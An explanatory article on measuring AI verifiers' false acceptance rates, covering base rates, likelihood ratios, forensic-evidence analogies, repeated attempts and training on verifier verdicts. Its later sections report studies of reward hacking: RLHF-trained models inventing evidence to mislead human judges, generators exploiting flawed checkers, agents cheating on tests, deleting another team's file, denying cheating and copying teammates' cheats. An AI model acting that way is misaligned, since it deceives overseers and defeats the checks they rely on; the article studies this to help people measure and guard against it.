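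| Rejected | 2,000 | 100 | 85 | 1,700 |

The estimated false acceptance rate is 295/1,995, or 15%. Adding up the samples without weighting them would give 42/127, or 33%, because people read a much larger share of the flagged outputs. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, which contained only two errors. The upper bound on its error rate is 6.3/200, or about 3%, which would mean 300 wrong outputs in the unflagged group instead of 95. Any money for extra labels should therefore go to unflagged outputs.

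### A model report

A tester could report one measured rate as follows. The numbers are invented.

> The verifier accepted 9 of 1,200 wrong outputs, a false acceptance rate of 0.75%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.3%. It rejected 1,131 and gave no clear verdict on 60, of which 45 were "unsure" verdicts and 15 were timeouts after one retry. The live system sends both to a person. If it let them through, the rate would be 69/1,200, or 5.8%. Of 1,200 correct outputs, the verifier accepted 1,080 (90%), rejected 84 (7%) and gave no clear verdict on 36 (3%). All outputs came from the generator now in use, and the verifier's model version, prompt, settings and tools, listed in an appendix, match the live system. The testers fixed the sample size in advance and removed no outputs after seeing the results. They took no more than one wrong output from any task, so the bound treats the wrong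 outputs as independent. Hidden software tests supplied the labels. Two experts who did not know the verdicts rechecked the 9 false acceptances, mixed with 191 randomly chosen outputs of both kinds, and changed no labels. The bound covers chance variation in the sample, but not errors that the hidden tests and experts missed, other kinds of task, or a new generator. The chance that an accepted output is wrong also depends on how often the generator is wrong.

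## How base rates change what an acceptance is worth

Someone who receives an accepted output needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability, the precision of acceptance, depends on the base rate of correct outputs as well as on the verifier.

### From acceptance rates to precision

Suppose a verifier accepts 96% of correct outputs and 75% of wrong ones, roughly the rates of a typical AI judge in the feedback experiment by Jain and colleagues. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, it accepts 864 of those and 75 of the 100 wrong ones, so 864 of 939 accepted outputs (92%) are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for any base rate:

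precision = (base rate × true acceptance rate) ÷ (base rate × true acceptance rate + (1 − base rate) × false acceptance rate)

| Base rate | Correct outputs accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong outputs accepted, per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 864 | 75 | 92% |
| 50% | 480 | 375 | 56% |
| 10% | 96 | 675 | 12% |

The 92% looks respectable until one remembers that 90% of the outputs were correct before any check.

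Odds make it easier to see how little the verifier adds. A base rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that an output is correct, and an acceptance changes those odds as follows:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (true acceptance rate ÷ false acceptance rate)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio of an acceptance. Here it is 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, so odds of 9 to 1 become 11.5 to 1. Accepting more correct outputs would barely help, because accepting all of them would raise the ratio only to 1/0.75, or 1.33. A larger improvement requires a lower false acceptance rate, and how much lower depends on the base rate.

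| Base rate | Highest false acceptance rate that gives 95% precision |
|---|---|
| 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.56% |

The true acceptance rate is held at 96% in these figures. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run a verifier on more than 500 wrong outputs, and see it accept none of them, to show that it meets the standard in the last row.

This lenient verifier's rejections are more informative than its acceptances. It rejects 4% of correct outputs and 25% of wrong ones, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.16 and cuts the odds that an output is correct to about a sixth of their previous value. Yet if 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the verifier rejects 61, and 36 of those are correct.

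### The false positive fallacy

Suppose a verifier accepts 96% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends on how many outputs were correct to begin with. It is about 5% when half of all outputs are correct, but about a third when only one in ten is.

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) named this mistake the false positive fallacy in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. Juries usually heard how rarely two people share a DNA profile by coincidence, but seldom how often laboratories report a match by mistake. Suppose the police test many people in a neighborhood, and the odds that any one of them left the sample are 1 to 1,000. If the laboratory reports a false match for 1% of the people whose profiles differ from the sample's, a reported match raises the odds to only 1 to 10. The chance that the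 person left the sample is then about 9%, although someone might infer 99% from the false positive rate.

A rarer DNA profile does not make up for laboratory errors. If only one person in a billion shares the profile and the laboratory never errs, a match turns odds of 1 to 1,000 that the suspect is the source into odds of a million to one. With a false positive probability of 1 in 10,000, the odds rise to only 10 to 1, because a false match is far more likely to come from a laboratory error than from coincidence.

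The same limit applies to a formal proof checker, even one that almost never accepts an invalid proof. Suppose bad translation into formal language turns 1% of false claims into true statements, and the checker accepts proofs of those statements. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of at most 100 for the original claim.

Thompson and colleagues describe the case of Timothy Durham, whom a Tulsa jury convicted of rape in 1993 although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. His alibi should have lowered the odds that he was the attacker before anyone considered the DNA, and a reported match is most likely to be false when those odds are low.

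The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that look for rare problems. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a language model that labels online content when only 0.1% of it breaks a policy. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable content, about half of what it flags is acceptable.

### A likelihood ratio for every verdict

Guyll and colleagues calculated a likelihood ratio for each verdict in their study of cartridge cases. The ratio was about 177 for an identification, with a 95% interval from 71 to over 1,000, and below 0.001 for an elimination (the firearms term for an exclusion). They did not know how often cartridge cases match in real casework, so they also plotted the probability of a match after each verdict at every possible base rate.

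Inconclusive verdicts were informative too. Examiners gave them for 6.5% of pairs from the same gun and 35.9% of pairs from different guns, a ratio of 0.18. If the odds were even beforehand, an inconclusive verdict lowers the chance that the same gun fired both from 50% to about 15%. Guyll and colleagues therefore want prosecutors to disclose such verdicts to the defense. The ratio was 0.31 for one model of gun and 0.018 for the other, so an inconclusive verdict can be much stronger evidence in some cases than in others.

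A tester can do the same for an AI verifier. The invented verifier in the model report above has these ratios:

| Verdict | Share of correct outputs | Share of wrong outputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 90% | 0.75% | 120 |
| No clear verdict | 3% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Reject | 7% | 94.25% | 0.07 |

When 10% of the submitted work is correct, 93% of the work this verifier accepts is correct. If its false acceptance rate is really at the upper bound of 1.3%, the likelihood ratio for an acceptance falls to 69, and the share of accepted work that is correct falls to 88%.

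Each ratio is an average over easy and hard cases. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, 2024) used the spread of examiners' answers in Monson and colleagues' study to estimate a separate ratio for each pair of bullets. For one matching pair, 30 of 52 examiners made an identification, and the ratio was about 5. For another, all 26 examiners did, and the ratio was over 100,000. The extreme values depend heavily on the statistical model, but the comparison still suggests that a verifier's average ratio shouldn't be applied to its hardest cases.

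### Correcting a judged pass rate

A developer may know only what share of outputs a verifier accepted. The verifier in the main example would accept 75% of outputs if none were correct and 96% if all were, so its pass rate can vary by only 21 percentage points. If it accepts 80%, its pass rate is 5 points above the minimum, so 5/21, or about 24%, of the outputs are correct. The earlier discussion of human labels used the same correction.

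Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show when an uncorrected pass rate is too high or too low. The two kinds of error cancel out when the share of correct outputs equals

false acceptance rate ÷ (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)

Below that point, the judge's pass rate is higher than the generator's true accuracy, and above it, the pass rate is lower. The point is 75% for a judge that accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. It is 95% for the verifier in the example, so that verifier's pass rate will nearly always be too high.

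The correction is unstable because the two acceptance rates are only 21 points apart. If the example's false acceptance rate were 72% instead of 75%, the estimate would rise from 24% to 33%, and at 78% it would fall to 11%. Chance alone could cause a 3-point error in the measured false acceptance rate even after people had labeled 800 wrong outputs.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. In this example, the best use of human labels is to label about seven wrong outputs for every correct one. Even with that ratio and unlimited AI verdicts, estimating the share of correct outputs to within 5 percentage points would take about 5,000 human labels. People could reach the same precision without the judge by checking a random sample of about 280 outputs.

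A judge is far more useful when its true and false positive rates are far apart. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. It answered "similar" for 87% of the similar pairs and 3% of the others. Because of this 84-point gap, the correction magnified errors only slightly. The researchers measured the rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704, which assumes that the rates were the same across the larger set.

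That assumption can fail badly when a developer compares two generators. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions. Its discernment was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one generator's rates for the other can reverse the result, and in one of Fiedler's corrected comparisons, the less accurate model ranked higher with high confidence. Jain and colleagues also assumed stable rates, but their estimates for new generators were off by at most 1.2 percentage points. They had human labels for five other generators on the same task, which may be why the assumption did less harm.

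A judge that misses most errors may report none, which leaves no figure to adjust for the errors it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often it raises false alarms. The judge in the study reported no defects in one part of the data, and the paper concludes that only human labels could bound the true rate there.

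### When errors are rare, people miss more of them

So far the verifier's two acceptance rates have stayed fixed while the base rate changed. When the verifier is a person, those rates often change with the base rate, because people miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, asked more than 200 forensic science trainees and untrained novices to judge 100 pairs of fingerprints each. When half the pairs did not match, participants wrongly called 45% of the non-matching pairs matches. When only 10% did not match, that error rate was 70%. Participants also missed fewer true matches (13% instead of 29%), so they were more willing to answer "match" but no worse at telling the pairs apart. Trainees and novices were equally affected, and comparing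 the prints region by region did not help.

These rates imply that a "match" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in the balanced condition and 1.2 when non-matches were rare. A "match" verdict is still more likely to be correct when true matches are common, but less likely than the balanced condition's ratio would imply.

Growns and colleagues did not test practicing examiners, whose error rates are far lower. The researchers think examiners probably see many more matching than non-matching pairs in casework, though nobody can know the true proportion. In the FBI's 2025 study, 80% of the pairs did not match. If examiners show the same effect, their false identification rate could be higher in casework than in that study.

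Expectation seems to be the cause. In an earlier experiment with 287 people, Growns and Kukucka (2021, *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*) found the effect only among participants who learned after each pair whether they had been right. But the effect doesn't depend on feedback if people are told the proportion. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, knowing the proportion in advance but getting no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average.

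AI reviewers can also react to a stated error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check 40 financial briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, against company filings. The reviewer caught all 12 errors when the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing for 29 of the 40 briefs and missed 9 of the 12 errors. With an added instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified, it still missed 7.

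The reviewer's behavior was partly sensible, because the prompt penalized each lookup as well as each missed error, making a full check worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The experiment covers one model and does not test whether an AI reviewer grows careless after many correct briefs, as people do. A judge with memory might become careless this way, but one that starts a new session for each output has no earlier cases to learn from.

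The earlier advice to fill a test with wrong outputs is safe for an AI judge that sees each output separately and gets no hint of the error rate. But with a human reviewer, a test in which half the outputs are wrong may make the false acceptance rate look too low. Mixing a few wrong outputs into the reviewer's ordinary work would give a more realistic figure.

Adding many more wrong outputs might reduce the effect itself. Growns and colleagues suggest using blind tests to put extra non-matching pairs into examiners' casework. Epping and colleagues tried something similar on a medical labeling platform, where 20% of the unlabeled cells were cancerous. Raising the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% among the images that came with feedback led people to miss fewer cancerous cells but raise more false alarms.

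### Estimating the base rate

An average base rate can hide the work that most needs checking. Suppose a generator gets 95% of 800 routine tasks right but only 20% of 200 hard ones. With the verifier from the main example, the results are:

| Work | Base rate | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tasks | 80% | 84% |
| Routine tasks | 95% | 96% |
| Hard tasks | 20% | 24% |

Someone who knew only the overall precision would put far too much trust in an accepted answer to a hard task. The true precision on hard tasks could be even lower than 24%, because Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject many more correct answers on hard problems.

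A developer should therefore estimate a base rate for each kind of task by randomly sampling outputs before the verifier filters them, then labeling the sample by human review or hidden tests. The tasks should be grouped by features known in advance, such as task type or input length. The developer should also make a separate estimate for each generator, because in Jain and colleagues' experiment the share of valid feedback on the same programs ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude Opus 3.

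One of Lijo's generators made no errors in 140 briefs, so the rule of three puts its error rate below about 2.1% if the briefs count as independent. This bound can't be extended to harder briefs. When errors are this rare, labelers are also more likely to miss them, so the estimated base rate of correct work will tend to be too high.

For the hardest work, people may be unable to label a sample. A developer can then calculate how high the base rate would have to be for acceptances to reach a target precision. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and dividing those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the prior odds needed. The base rate would have to be 94% with a likelihood ratio of 1.28, but only 14% with a ratio of 120.

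The generator's results on the hardest tasks that people can still check help the developer judge whether such a base rate is plausible. If it solves 30% of those, the developer has little reason to assume a higher figure for tasks too hard for people to check. A base rate somewhat below 30% would still be enough for the second verifier if its likelihood ratio holds on the harder tasks and the generator gets only one attempt at each.

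## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass

A false acceptance rate measured on one ordinary output per task can be far too low for the outputs that users receive. Many AI systems generate answers until one passes, submit the highest-scoring answer out of many, or train the generator on the verifier's verdicts. All three practices favor outputs that pass, including wrong ones.

### Many comparisons behind one match

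In forensics, the simplest form of this problem arises when one reported match rests on many comparisons. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) looks at how examiners decide whether a particular tool cut a wire. The blade leaves fine scratches on the cut end. The examiner makes a test cut with the tool in a sheet of the same metal, then slides the wire along that cut under a microscope, looking for a position where the scratches line up.

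To reach the single conclusion the court hears, an examiner comparing a 2 mm wire with a 15 mm test cut makes at least 15 separate comparisons, because the wire fits along the cut about 7.5 times without overlapping and the blade has two sides. Software that moves the image one pixel at a time makes about 40,000 comparisons, although neighboring positions overlap so much that these are far from independent.

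If each comparison has a chance e of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in n comparisons is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error per comparison | 10 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | Most comparisons that keep the chance below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 0.7% | 7% | about 50% | 99.9% | 14 |
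| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 105 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1,053 |

With an error rate of 0.7% per comparison, even the 15 comparisons in the wire example give a 10% chance of at least one false match. Nobody has measured error rates for wires, so Vanderplas and colleagues took the 0.7% from a study of firearms examiners.

They call this figure a false discovery rate, which normally means the share of declared matches that are false. That share depends on the base rate, but the formula requires the false positive rate.

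The label here is probably a bigger mistake than the number. The 0.7% seems to come from an early report on the Ames II study, for which Monson and colleagues later gave a false positive rate of 0.656% on bullets. More seriously, this rate covers a whole examination of a bullet, during which the examiner may already have tried several alignments. The risk at one position along a wire could therefore be smaller, and the true chance of a false match in 100 positions could be well below 50%.

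Database searches multiply comparisons in the same way. Vanderplas and colleagues point out that the size of the FBI's fingerprint database contributed to Brandon Mayfield's arrest, because a larger database is more likely to contain a very similar print from a different person.

When a generator cannot solve a problem, each new attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept a wrong output. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 wrong attempts.

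### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Usually the generator can solve some problems, so some attempts are correct. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct attempts with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The system submits the first attempt that passes. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- It is correct and passes, with probability pt.
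- It is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It fails, and the system tries again.

Failed attempts only delay the result. Whenever an attempt finally passes, the chance that it is correct is:

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer within n attempts equals the precision of acceptance multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. More attempts bring the chance of a pass closer to 1 but don't change the precision, so the chance of success can't exceed the precision.

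With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, 18% of attempts are correct and pass, and 8% are wrong and pass. The ceiling is 0.18/0.26, or 69%.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is correct | At least one attempt passes | The submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.8% | 69% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 69% |

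After 20 attempts, the generator has almost certainly found a correct answer, but the system submits a wrong one 31% of the time. With a single attempt, it would have submitted a wrong answer 8% of the time and nothing 74% of the time. Much of the effect of repeated attempts is to make the system submit answers, some of them wrong, when it would otherwise have submitted nothing.

Cutting false acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling to 96%, while accepting every correct attempt would raise it only to 71%.

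The table assumes that every problem is equally hard, but in practice difficulty varies widely. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

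As attempts accumulate, unequal task difficulty also lowers the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Suppose the generator solves half of the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is still 20%, and the verifier is unchanged.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
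| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% | 69% |
| 5 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| 20 | 43% | 51% | 6% | 46% |

Most tasks the generator can solve are accepted within a few attempts. Later attempts are mostly wrong answers to tasks it can't solve, and the verifier passes 10% of those answers. Going from 5 attempts to 20 adds 3 correct answers and 24 wrong ones per 100 tasks. Iyengar cites earlier work by Stroebl and colleagues, who found that the best number of attempts is often small.

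With a very good verifier, a moderate number of attempts does little harm. Iyengar shows that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most n × f, where n is the number of attempts and f is the false acceptance rate. With 20 attempts and a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, this bound is 2 percentage points. With a rate of 10%, it is 200 points, which is uninformative because the success rate can't fall by more than 100.

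### Choosing the highest score

Some systems make a fixed number of attempts, score them all and submit the highest-scoring one. Average precision then no longer limits the success rate. Iyengar shows that as the number of attempts grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct outputs among those at the very top of the scoring range. That share can be higher or lower than average precision.

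The hypothetical verifier below scores 1,000 attempts, 200 of them correct. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts 180 correct attempts and 80 wrong ones, the same rates as before.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 140 | 50 | 74% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 38 | 24 | 61% |
| Above 0.99 | 2 | 6 | 25% |

If the system submits the top-scoring attempt out of five, the answer is correct 53% of the time. This rises to 61% with ten attempts, then falls to 59% with 20 and 41% with 100. With enough attempts, the top-scoring one nearly always comes from the top score band, where only a quarter of the outputs are correct. If the system instead submits the first attempt that scores above 0.5, the answer is correct 69% of the time.

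If all eight outputs in the top band had been correct, more attempts would have kept improving the result. A developer can tell which situation applies only by labeling outputs from that band. Such outputs are scarce, and in this example collecting 100 of them would mean scoring about 12,500 attempts.

A reward model can also look better at choosing between attempts than it is, because it may give higher scores to any attempt at an easy task. In Iyengar's data from SWE-bench Verified, a correct attempt outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from any tasks, but 75% when both came from the same task. The lower figure is the better guide for a system that picks the best attempt at one task.

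An extreme score should lower confidence when an output can reach it in a way that has little to do with being correct. In the example, a score between 0.5 and 0.9 is 11 times as common among correct outputs as among wrong ones. A score above 0.99 is only 1.3 times as common among correct outputs, so the higher score is much weaker evidence of correctness.

### A signature that matched too well

The Howland will case, which ended in 1868, centered on a signature that arguably matched a genuine one too closely. Sylvia Ann Howland, a wealthy woman from New Bedford, Massachusetts, had died in 1865. Her niece, Hetty Robinson, claimed the estate under a signed page that rejected any later will. The executor argued that Robinson had forged the signature by tracing a genuine one.

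Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, testified for the executor. His son Charles had compared every pair among 42 of Howland's signatures, checking 30 downstrokes in each, and found that corresponding downstrokes coincided about one time in five. Two genuine signatures would therefore agree on about six of the 30. The disputed signature agreed with the genuine one on all 30. Benjamin Peirce multiplied one-fifth by itself 30 times and concluded that such agreement would practically never happen by chance.

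The multiplication assumes that the downstrokes vary independently, which is doubtful. Someone who signs twice at the same desk with the same pen may repeat the whole signature closely, so the true chance of such a match was probably much higher than Peirce's figure. His conclusion could still be right, because near-perfect agreement is expected from tracing but not from ordinary signing. The court ruled against Robinson on a point of evidence law and never decided whether the signature was forged.

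A program can pass every visible test because someone wrote the expected answers into it. On a hard task, honest attempts usually fail some tests, so a perfect score after a run of failures is a reason to read the program. A perfect score on an easy task is not suspicious, because most honest attempts get one.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Unlike selection, training changes the generator so that it produces more of whatever scored highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

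*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. It used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small for the time. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs, and training rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people checking programs mostly tried a few simple tests.

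The researchers then asked 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
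|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase. The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write incorrect programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people tried.

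Later work has weakened the conclusion that ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models scoring the answers never saw the stories. The model answering the questions usually saw only the start of a story, which in about 86 to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. Training could therefore still teach it to sound correct, even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

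Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full stories and using a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the score rose. They then cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, including the newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy stayed near chance but again did not fall as the score rose. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result, but they did not test which of the other changes mattered.

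Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder fault. The original paper's first author told them that the missing story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the full text either. They reply that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the restriction.

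Together the two papers support the narrower claim that if a verifier lacks the information it needs to tell correct work from incorrect work, training on its verdicts can reward persuasion, and people may then accept more of the errors. A developer should therefore make sure that the verifier can see the evidence before trying to correct its preferences in writing style.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

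The damage a verifier's errors do in training depends largely on whether the generator can learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* draws this conclusion from 58 studies of reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers.

In a common form of this training, the generator makes several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that earn more reward than the group's average. Suppose the verifier's errors are random and their probability depends only on whether the output is correct. Correct attempts then earn a reward with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, so the average advantage of being correct is t − f, the verifier's discernment. If discernment is positive, training still pushes the generator toward correct answers, though less strongly than it would without verifier errors. If it is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong answers, and if it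 is negative, training pushes the generator toward wrong ones.

In one study covered by the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a discernment of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30%, although the theory predicts only slower learning. Slower learning also lowers final accuracy if the training budget is fixed.

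False acceptances seem to harm training somewhat more than false rejections do. In a coding experiment with the verifier's discernment held at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. Training with an accurate verifier gave a score of 20.8.

Errors that follow a pattern can be far worse than random ones. Suppose a verifier accepts any output with a certain feature and rejects every other wrong output. If 1% of the generator's wrong outputs have the feature at first, a test will show a false acceptance rate of 1%. But training reinforces those outputs, so the feature spreads and the rate climbs toward 100%, whereas a verifier that accepted a random 30% of wrong outputs would have stayed at 30%.

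In *Checking the Checkers*, Egashira and colleagues built such flaws into a checker for arithmetic problems. After training with one flaw, the generator answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. With another flaw, its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A third flaw took effect only half the time, and the generator did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how often the rewarded feature appeared before training and how much extra reward it brought.

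Verifiers with natural flaws have failed in similar ways. In one experiment with an AI judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, most of them when the generator settled on one kind of worthless output that the judge accepted. The researchers also searched the judge's own likely outputs for text it would wrongly accept. Retraining the judge on this text prevented the collapses, but a new search still found text that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.

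A high false acceptance rate does not always lead to exploitation. Researchers trained a model on MBPP's original tests, which accept many programs that stricter tests reject. The training score was about 8 points too high, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. False acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps, presumably because the model found no general way to cause them.

Occasional checks against ground truth only partly make up for a flawed checker. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using an accurate checker at every tenth step meant that progress was delayed rather than stalled, but preventing a collapse required an accurate checker at every second step. Even then, the generator kept producing the feature that fooled the flawed checker.

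This evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model. The generators rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### How often current models cheat

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting the check instead of doing the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case from frontier training in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. The company found out only when the system crashed in July 2026.

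The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than most of their rivals, according to results that the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table also includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story about the tracker.

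| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | InternetUA |

The table compares models with each other and does not track change over time. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate also shows that being new does not guarantee a low rate. An average can hide a problem confined to one scenario, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

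Other tests give higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for forbidden shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower limits because the language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. Asking the models was not a reliable way to find those cases, since they often failed to acknowledge cheating.

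Whether an agent cheats can depend as much on its situation as on the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

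It is not clear whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero compares several studies and finds that they disagree, with exceptions for particular model families. AISI found no clear trend either and suspects that training methods matter more than capability.

Even when an agent rarely cheats, cheating can account for a large share of the outputs that pass. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of runs on a hard task and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 10% of the time. Of every 1,000 runs, 50 pass by cheating and 95 pass honestly, so 34% of the passes are cheats. If the agent cheats in only 0.8% of runs, 7% of the passes are cheats.

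A review by Cursor, which makes AI coding software, found a much larger share. According to Rogero, Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The retrieved code may well have been correct. If so, passing it was a false acceptance only if the verifier was supposed to check the model's ability to write the code, rather than the code itself.

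### Measuring selected and trained outputs

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the answers the system submits. A tester can run the whole system on a set of tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same selection rule as in live use, and have experts or hidden tests check the sample. This measures precision after selection without assuming anything about independence or difficulty.

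The sample should record which attempt produced each answer. In the example where half of the tasks were impossible, 69% of answers accepted on the first attempt were correct, compared with only about 11% of those accepted on attempts six through twenty. A developer who saw that pattern would stop after five attempts or have a person review any answers accepted later. The developer should set the limit before the run starts, because extending it until an answer passes would defeat its purpose.

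Users need the number of attempts too. Vanderplas and colleagues want forensic examiners to report how many database entries they searched, how many candidates the search returned and how many they examined by hand. A report on an AI system could say:

The system made up to five attempts at each of 600 tasks, about 1,900 in all, and submitted the first output that the verifier accepted for each task. It submitted 403 answers, of which 240 (60%) were correct, and gave no answer to the other 197 tasks.

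Each revision the verifier sees counts as an attempt, and so does each new prompt a developer tries until the verifier approves. When several agents share a record of earlier work, Vaid's results suggest removing cheats from the record rather than just marking them as rejected.

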